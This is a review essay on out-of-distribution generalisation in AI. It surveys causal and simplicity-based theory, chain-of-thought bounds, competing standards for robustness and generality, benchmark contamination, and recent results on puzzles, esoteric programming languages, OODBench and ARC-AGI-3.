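The first large comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), was discouraging. It compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other special methods on seven image collections, each made up of several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% on the held-out domains,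 against 84.5% for the best result in earlier papers.

That margin over earlier papers is weak evidence by itself, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most of their predecessors and randomly cropped and recoloured the training pictures. Stronger evidence is that the special methods gained no consistent advantage when they had the same network and tuning. Choosing settings was part of the difficulty, because without data from the new domain, deciding which version of a model to keep also requires an assumption about that domain. Many papers had not explained how they made that choice.

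In six of the seven collections, the domains differed in how the pictures looked but probably not in how clues related to labels. IRM was not designed for such cases. A fairer test of the idea behind it would use data where people know something about the causes, because a relation between cause and effect should hold under changes that break mere correlations.

Nastl and Hardt ran such a test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to pick the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education, sex and former smoking. A wider set added features such as obesity and diet, which may be both causes and effects of diabetes. The full set also contained consequences of diabetes, such as high blood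 pressure. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and tested them in a new domain, which for diabetes meant people of a different race.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features were more accurate than models trained only on causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. Their accuracy also didn't drop more between domains than that of the causal models. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods did about as well as standard models trained on the causal features.

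As Nastl and Hardt point out, none of this contradicts the theory, which shows that causal features give the best worst-case error when the other features may change by any amount. The theory also assumes that the data include all the direct causes. Real data often lack some of them, and real shifts are often mild. High blood pressure remains a good sign of diabetes in most populations, so excluding it from a model discards useful information to guard against a change that doesn't happen. For predicting deaths in hospital, the strict causal selection kept 5 of 7,491 features. In artificial data, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

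In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) made this trade-off precise for linear regression, assuming the learner also has a few labelled examples from the new setting. Causal knowledge supplies a short list of candidate models. For skin cancer, one candidate might use only two causes of the disease, and another might add a symptom whose link to the disease may vary with skin tone. The learner trains each candidate on plentiful old data and uses the new examples to choose between them.

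Success depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new setting. Ignoring constant factors, the learner needs about log(M)/Δ new examples to choose well among M candidates. With fewer, no algorithm can do so reliably, even with unlimited old data. A learner without causal knowledge needs on the order of d/ε new examples to get within ε of the best possible error with d features. When the margin is wide enough, causal knowledge can reduce this to the order of d. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that means tens of examples instead of thousands. Large shifts produce wide margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different. This fits what Nastl and Hardt saw in their artificial data, but the result doesn't help a system that must be right before it has seen any labelled example from the new setting.

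### Simplicity

A different assumption is that the true rule is the simplest one that fits the data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an image generator trained on pictures of circles. The circles were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background, which gives eight combinations. The training data contained 50,000 pictures of each of four combinations: a base case and the three that differed from it in one respect. The generator then produced accurate pictures of the other four combinations.

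To study why, Ge and colleagues trained a small network to copy three numbers, using inputs near the same four combinations. It copied the unseen combinations correctly too. They also trained over a hundred networks to copy correctly on the familiar combinations but give wrong answers on the others. Those networks had a larger sum of squared weights, which Ge and colleagues take as a measure of complexity. By that measure, the network that generalised was the simplest.

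Their theorems assume that this always holds. Among all the models that fit the source perfectly, the true one has the lowest complexity R. The learner then minimises its training error plus a multiple of R, which is what weight decay does when R is the sum of squared weights. The result depends on how clearly the true model stands out:

- With a constant gap, every rival is more complex than the true model by at least a fixed amount Δ. The extra error in the new setting then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples and logarithmic factors are left out. One part of the bound grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes that part four times as large.
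- With a vanishing gap, rivals can be almost as simple as the true model, but then their parameters must be almost the same too. If the difference in complexity is δ, the parameters differ by at most δ^τ. The extra error shrinks as 1/n^(1−2/(3τ)). The theorem requires τ to be at least 9, and at τ = 9 ten times as much data divides the bound by about 8.4 instead of 10.

These guarantees cover covariate shift in models with few parameters relative to the data, so they don't apply directly to today's largest networks. They also require a measure of simplicity that suits the problem. In Marcus's task, choosing the smallest weights for a single layer of connections gives the answer that people consider wrong. The last digit never varies in training, so the smallest-weight solution sets the last connection to zero and follows the rule "copy the number but end in 0", even though "copy the number"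 sounds simpler. The network that copied three numbers succeeded because each number had varied in its training data and only the combinations were new.

### Building long tasks from familiar steps

Language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A long problem may be new even though every step in it is familiar. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied a model that learns only the individual steps and then applies them one after another. If the task has T steps and the model writes k tokens at each, then

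error on the whole task ≤ C · k · (sum of the errors on the T steps)

where C does not depend on T. The intuition is that the final answer can be wrong only if some step went wrong. If each of nine steps fails 1% of the time, at most 9% of the answers are wrong. The sum still grows with the length of the task, and Liang and colleagues constructed a case in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so no better formula of this kind is possible.

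Part of each step's error comes from having too little training data. Since the model uses the same weights for every step, it can pool the data from all of them, and this error's contribution to the bound grows only as √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples per step. With n fixed, quadrupling the number of steps doubles this contribution.

The theorem assumes that the steps in the long task come from the same distributions as the training steps. If they don't, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest difference, across all models in the class, between error on the training steps and error on the steps in the task. This term plays the same role as the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Reasoning in steps therefore moves the OOD problem from the whole task to its steps, which helps if the steps are familiar.

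Liang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The model had to apply a series of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string made from six symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of different lengths.

| Training examples | Writes out steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
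| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step chains | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three- and five-step chains | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Models did much better when they wrote out the steps. Even when one operation had appeared in training only on its own, never in a chain, they scored between 67% and 87% on nine-step tests, depending on the operation. Average accuracy on seven-step tests fell from 85% to 68% when models no longer wrote down the remaining operations and the current string at each step.

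The table also shows a limit of the theory's main assumption. A model trained on three-step chains got 99.3% of three-step problems right. If its steps had stayed equally reliable, it would have solved about 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. The steps in longer problems were probably less familiar, for example because the list of remaining operations was longer than any in training. The theory also leaves out reinforcement learning and search during use, both important in today's reasoning models, so it explains only part of how those models handle long problems.

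### What a general solution could mean

The counting argument rules out a method that works for every possible kind of new case. Even Marcus's rule against running into big things depends on the assumption that big things are solid, so a car that followed it strictly would brake for a cloud of steam.

It is more reasonable to demand a system whose assumptions fit a very wide range of the situations it will meet. No theorem rules out such a system, but mathematics alone can't settle whether a given system meets this demand, because that also depends on the world. This also applies to systems pretrained on huge amounts of text. Zhai proves that the representation pretraining learns is the best one for the class of tasks that fit the associations in the pretraining data, but someone has to know in advance that a new task belongs to that class.

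For trustworthy AI, it also matters whether anyone can check the assumption. A hospital can test whether its new patients' records look like the old ones. Zhao describes recent work on learners that compare the new inputs with the old and either return a classifier with a guarantee or refuse to give one. But the hospital would still need some confirmed diagnoses from the new patients, because it cannot tell from unlabelled records whether the same symptoms still point to the same diseases.

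## What would count as solving the problem?

Whether a system generalises well enough depends on which situations count and how well it must do in them. People who say AI must "solve" OOD generalisation have at least six different standards in mind, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Standard | A system meets it if it | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift | behaves correctly on any input or task | neither, since nothing can meet it |
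| Declared shifts | behaves correctly under changes that its developers listed in advance | trustworthiness |
| No drop | does as well on unfamiliar tests as on familiar ones | trustworthiness |
| Greater complexity | solves longer or more complex problems than any in its training data | both |
| Efficient learning | learns new tasks with as little practice as people need | AGI |
| Safe failure | notices unfamiliar cases and then stops, asks or hands over | trustworthiness |

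### Every shift, or a declared list

Nobody tests for correct behaviour under every shift, because no test could cover every possible input and, as the no-free-lunch count shows, no learner could pass. People use the standard in arguments instead, as when Marcus says that outliers have no general solution. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the standard isn't well defined, because calling a system "general" has a clear meaning only after someone has specified a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time, data and computing the system may use.

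Even then, a tiny change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as general. If it has to succeed on 95% of tasks and does exactly that, it no longer qualifies once the tasks it can't do become slightly more common. Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is general. This shouldn't cause much alarm, because the same limit applies to nearly every question about what programs do, and engineers still verify particular programs. Majumdar adds that people don't meet any formal definition of generality either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines.

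Developers can test a system against a declared list of shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used such lists to test 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One list had 38 ways of corrupting an image, including blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. Another test let an attacker change every pixel by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range.

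Image classifiers' success on artificial changes was at best a weak guide to their success on seven natural shifts. Some of these shifts consisted of photographs that other researchers had collected in a different way. Others consisted of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but to which classifiers gave inconsistent answers. A declared list of the changes a system can handle therefore reassures only users whose conditions are on it. Safety engineers rely on the same idea when they specify a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The idea is much less useful for AGI, because nobody can list a general system's tasks in advance.

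### No drop, and effective robustness

Researchers can also collect a second test under new conditions and compare the scores. ImageNetV2, for example, repeats the ImageNet test set with small differences in how the pictures were gathered. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), a model that gets 75% on ImageNet should ideally get 75% on ImageNetV2 too, because people can. Most ImageNet models at the time lost about 12 percentage points.

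A small drop in accuracy from the familiar test to the unfamiliar one is not enough to make a model useful. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) points out that a model with terrible scores on both tests still counts as robust. Comparing drops can also mislead. Taori and colleagues imagine model A, which falls from 80% to 75%, and model B, which falls from 90% to 76%. B loses far more accuracy but is slightly better on the unfamiliar test.

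Part of the difficulty is that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under a shift as well. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts, which they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the familiar test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. β comes from converting each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line to the results of 78 models with no special robustness training. On ImageNetV2, the line fitted almost perfectly.

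Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 80% on the familiar test will score 68% on the shifted one, and that a model scoring 90% will score 81%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = +7 points, and model B's is 76 − 81 = −5 points. Values in the study were usually smaller. One of the best among the more accurate models was +2.1 points, so even that model was far from eliminating the drop.

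A model can become less sensitive to a shift, and so gain effective robustness, while becoming less accurate overall. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method causes. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But for one common type of network, robustness methods lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

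The measure also assumes that the same test set resembles every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original version uses a single in-distribution test set. If two models were trained on different collections of pictures, that test set may resemble only one model's training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

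A hospital can rely on a model's published accuracy only if that accuracy is high enough and barely drops on new data. This no-drop standard matters less for AGI because it compares scores on one fixed task. People meet it on ImageNetV2, where an experiment found them about as accurate as on the original ImageNet.

### More complex problems than those in training

Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, propose to measure reasoning by whether a model can handle solutions more complex than any it learned from. They call this complexity OOD generalisation. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. If K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution y from the problem x, a test problem is complexity-OOD when

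K(y_test | x_test) > the largest K(y_train | x_train) in the training data

A second version applies to the input itself, so that a crowded street scene is more complex than a red cube on a plain background.

Generalising to more complex problems differs from generalising to longer inputs. A row of a thousand identical letters is long but easy to describe, while a three-line logic puzzle may take many steps to solve. It also differs from what most tests of compositional generalisation measure, because they recombine a limited number of familiar parts, while complexity has no upper limit.

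Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Samiei and colleagues use substitutes. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they counted the arithmetic operations in the human-written solutions, and for harder competition problems, they counted the tokens. In both cases, accuracy fell as the count rose, though less steeply for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini than for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. The pattern doesn't show in the average GSM8K score because most of the problems need only a few operations. All these models are now old, so we can learn more from the results about the method than about what AI can do today.

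The formula and the substitutes measure slightly different things. A short program can multiply numbers of any length, so by the formula 47 × 89 is hardly more complex than 3 × 4, although Samiei and colleagues use products like these to illustrate a difference in complexity. Counting steps is closer to what they mean. Their GSM8K analysis shows that models did worse on harder problems, but not that the hardest problems were more complex than everything in the models' training data.

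Despite these difficulties, the standard matters for both AGI and trust. A general system would have to take on projects longer than any its developers had examples of, and its users would need to know how long a project can get before mistakes become common.

### Learning as efficiently as people

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Someone who at first fails at a new kind of problem may still show intelligence in this sense by mastering it within an hour. High skill by itself is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task such as chess with enough built-in knowledge or practice.

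The definition takes three things into account. Each is a fraction of H(Sol), the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Generalisation difficulty is H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol), where TrainSol is the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If a good solution takes 1,000 bits and 400 of them are still missing when TrainSol is known, the difficulty is 0.4.
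- Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise. If that saves 300 of the 1,000 bits, the value is 0.3.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising, added up over all the steps.

A system is more intelligent than another that reaches the same skill if it started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience, or if it overcame a greater generalisation difficulty.

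Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Its program is longer than the simplest rule, but it prepared the learner better for a new point.

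Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so Chollet and others build tests that approximate them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player faces a series of small games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

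Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is the upper-median performer among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. Many people would therefore fail to reach 100%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the tests but not of the definition, since researchers could instead measure how quickly a system learns bookkeeping or plumbing. Efficient learning is not enough to make a system trustworthy, because a robot that learned to drive in ten hours could still cause an accident in the first hour.

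### Are people general?

People fail badly at some tasks that are only slightly unusual. Chollet describes experiments with a puzzle in which the player has to find the shortest route through a set of points. People solve small versions quickly and almost perfectly. When the experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest methods, picking far-away points to build the route. People are also excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

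The evidence on long problems is less clear. Samiei and colleagues say that people with enough attention and working memory can reliably multiply numbers of any length, while Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of something people can't do. Both could be right if Samiei and colleagues allow pen and paper and Chollet doesn't. But even on paper, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products, and a person who gets each one right 99.9% of the time would make a mistake in about one attempt in ten.

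Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human generality is an illusion. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is much weaker than a good chess program. They argue that people are good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and think they are general only because they can't see their own blind spots.

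Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

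This is a good argument against treating people as proof that the strictest standard is attainable. It has less force against efficient learning as a standard. By Chollet's measure, it proves little that Carlsen is weaker than a chess program, because the program's developers supplied its skill, whereas Carlsen had to acquire his. Chollet also accepts that people are general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, though they would include important tasks that people can't do. The two sides disagree mostly about the word "general" and about whether human abilities should set the range of tasks.

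Another reply is that people recover from their failures and learn from them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course. It contrasts people with Claude Code, a programming agent that failed repeatedly at a chess-endgame task even though it had already loaded a chess library that it could have used to check its proposed positions.

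*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and analysed 144 completed games by 64 players. Players failed to reach an intended goal in 1,002 attempts, and recovered from 916 of those failures (91%). They also corrected 11 of the 15 wrong ideas about the rules that they had accepted as true.

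AI systems did about as well. Liu and colleagues compared the players with 119 successful runs by language models with harnesses, software that helps a model remember, plan and test ideas. In those runs, the models recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts (89%) and corrected 451 of 593 wrong beliefs (76%). Because the analysis left out people who gave up and AI runs that failed, it can't show how often either group gets stuck for good. It confirms that people recover from most failures in unfamiliar games, but recovery no longer clearly separates them from the best AI systems.

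### Noticing the unfamiliar and failing safely

The loosest standard allows a system to fail on an unfamiliar problem as long as it notices and does something harmless. *Cognitive Dark Matter* similarly argues that developers should aim for failures that people can detect and interpret, as well as for fewer failures. Safety engineers use this standard when they require a vehicle to recognise that it is leaving its operational design domain.

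Testing whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs involves at least two error rates. Suppose a diagnostic model receives 1,000 scans, 50 of them from a type of machine it has never encountered. It refers 45 of those to a doctor, along with 95 ordinary scans that it could have handled. The doctor has 140 scans to read, and the model misses five unfamiliar ones. A model that referred every scan would miss none, but it would be useless. The hospital therefore has to decide how much extra work it will accept for each unfamiliar scan caught.

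People seem fairly good at noticing that they don't understand something. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human players said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it, and they accepted a wrong rule 15 times. The successful AI runs contained 29 such admissions and 593 wrong conclusions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the AI systems wrote their conclusions in notes and code, while people probably left many of theirs unspoken. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right about blind spots, people don't notice all their limits either.

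### Why success is hard to certify

A good score is evidence of OOD generalisation only if the test was new to the model. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or close relatives of them appear in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In test-set contamination, the model has seen the test items themselves or near copies, and may remember the answers. In task contamination, it has seen other examples from the same benchmark. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason its way through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one mostly by applying familiar patterns.

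Even developers who try to remove test questions from their training data miss most semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that would teach a model how to solve a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the competition site CodeForces. These are low estimates, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

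Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. It didn't rise on a related test of detective stories, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on that test before the training. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Keeping some questions secret therefore doesn't prevent contamination if they closely resemble the public ones.

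The makers of ARC encountered the same problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a new form of overfitting that affects even tests with private questions. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers from an earlier ARC test, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

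Contamination can also end a test's usefulness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a leading programming test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on the newer test's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models may have become much better at programming, more familiar with this kind of task, or both. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without access to the training data.

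Most of the standards are hard to apply when the training data are undisclosed. To interpret effective robustness, researchers need to know which test is familiar to the model. For a complexity-OOD test, they need to know the most complex example in the training data, and Chollet's measure requires a full account of the system's priors and experience. Outsiders have none of this information for closed models. Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because contamination can inflate a score but rarely explains a low one.

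The problem is more serious for claims about AGI than for claims about trust. A hospital can test a model on scans it took after the model's training ended, which the model can't have memorised. Some of those scans may closely resemble the training examples, so a good result wouldn't prove that the model generalises far beyond them. But the hospital only needs to know how well the model works on its own patients, and the test is sound for that purpose as long as future patients resemble those in the test.

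## How well do current models handle the unfamiliar?

The third premise of Marcus's argument is that systems built with present methods sometimes fail on unfamiliar cases, and that nobody can reliably predict when. Experiments can test this premise more directly than the others, but those from 2025 and 2026 give very different impressions. In one, a model couldn't apply two simple operations in a combination it hadn't practised. In another, a model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. The experiments used models of very different size and age, and differed in what was unfamiliar to the model.

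### Two operations on four letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University asked whether models that write out their reasoning can do so for problems unlike their training examples. The training data of commercial models are secret, so the team trained small transformers from scratch on strings of four letters. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the string after each. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. Another rotated the string, so ABCD became DABC.

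The model got every problem right when it had seen the pair of operations in training. When both operations were familiar but the pair was new, it got 0.01% right, and when an operation was new, it got none right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer ones. Sometimes a model reached the right answer through the wrong steps, which can happen because these two operations give the same result in either order. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed most of the failures. The team concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

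That conclusion is much broader than the experiment. The network had four layers and was trained only on these strings, which did little to teach it to combine operations in general. Qwen3-4B, a model already pretrained on ordinary text, did much better on Liang and colleagues' similar string problems, even when a chain included an operation it had practised only in isolation.

The Arizona State experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasoning steps without having learned the rule behind them. But its results fit the second half of Marcus's premise poorly, because anyone who knew the training data could have predicted most of the failures.

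### Longer and longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested commercial reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

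The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that part of the collapse came from the test. The models had to list every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens, but a 13-disk puzzle needs about 82,000 at ten tokens a move. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry rival pairs across, had no solution, yet the test counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones.

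These objections explain the results for the largest puzzles but not for the smaller ones. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake after about 100. It also solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected this was because larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The programming result is inconclusive because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise.

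A sudden collapse also doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve about 97% of five-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and practically none with 15 disks. The experiment therefore shows only that these models, all now old, were unreliable over long sequences.

### Familiar problems in obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models familiar problems to solve in unfamiliar programming languages. They wrote 80 exercises, from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. Models had to solve each one in five "esoteric" languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges. Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of these languages.

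Few programs in these languages exist, and companies have no commercial reason to train models on them. For each language, the table gives the number of public projects with its tag on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the best score any model achieved with any method.

| Language | How programs work | GitHub projects | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | ordinary commands | 684,596 | 100 |
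| Brainfuck | eight commands that move along a memory tape | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | instructions on a grid, followed in any direction | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | nothing but functions applied to functions | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | dialogue between characters in a play | 11 | 2.5 |

The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. They received the language's documentation but could not search the web. Three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In the main comparison, with or without these examples, models solved only problems from the easiest group of 20. The best result overall was nine of the 80 problems, which GPT-5.4 solved when it could run its Befunge-98 programs, see what went wrong and revise them up to five times.

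The 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 arises partly because languages like Befunge-98 are rare and partly because their inventors made them hard to use. Most professional programmers would struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck after reading the manual once. Sharma and Chopra call this difficulty the more important cause. Their figures suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation, since models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects, and better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace.

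The models knew how to solve every problem and had a full description of the language, but they usually couldn't combine the two. This still supports the first half of Marcus's premise for the models of early 2026. However, GPT-5.4 is a poor guide to later systems. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, it scored 0.2% in March 2026, and a successor scored 62.7% six months later.

### Common objects that are easy to miss

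*OODBench* (February 2026) uses ordinary photographs to test how models handle the unfamiliar. Models that work with both pictures and text learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, so it makes little sense to look for a category of object they have never seen. But captions usually describe a picture's main subject and leave out details such as a banana half hidden behind a kettle or the odd shape of a crushed bicycle in the background. The benchmark counts an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form.

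In theory, the strength of the link between a picture x and a description c is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c)) ]

Here p(x, c) is how often the picture and description occur together, and p(x) · p(c) is how often they would by chance. If a description is no more likely with one picture than with any other, the value is zero. Nobody knows these probabilities, so *OODBench* estimates the value with models trained to match pictures to captions. An object is a candidate if its name scores unusually low for the picture it is in. The case counts as hard if all the matching models give it a low score, and simple if only some do. People then check the selection.

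The final test has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard cases, each with a yes-or-no question. Further questions progress from whether an object is present to how many there are, and then to reasoning about them. All ten models tested did notably worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, even though the categories were common.

Some of that drop came from how the test cases were chosen. The matching models were trained on the same kind of data as the models under test, so cases that are difficult for one group will tend to be difficult for the other. Small and half-hidden objects are also harder for people, so the test can't separate unfamiliarity from poor visibility. The distinction matters less for a driver-assistance system, which has to detect a half-hidden child whatever makes the child hard to see. Users are also least likely to expect failures on common objects.

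### Games without instructions

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* uses a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. No game uses letters, numbers or symbols such as a key or a green light, so knowledge of language and culture doesn't help.

The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They wrote programs to solve the games and rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They rejected levels that random key presses would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The 110 private games used for scoring are harder than the 25 public ones and rely largely on different mechanics.

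A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first three levels gets at most 40%.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on a standard setup that lets a model keep notes as it plays. The run cost about $26,000. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, according to two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

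A model could score 79% by finishing every level with about 12% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing most games as well as people and getting stuck in the rest. The second case would be more worrying for anyone who had to rely on the model.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize announced that Astra had beaten human performance on 96% of levels. This must refer to the same setup, because a model that did so could not have a total score of only 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%, again with an adapter from the provider.

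Whether the higher figures show greater ability depends on what the harness adds. If it only stores notes more efficiently, the model still has to work out how to play. If it contains advice on playing such games, some of the intelligence comes from the people who wrote it. Such help can be highly specific. The foundation had already found that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard scores are therefore safer evidence, although part of the rise since March may come from the new setup, because the first official tests used no harness.

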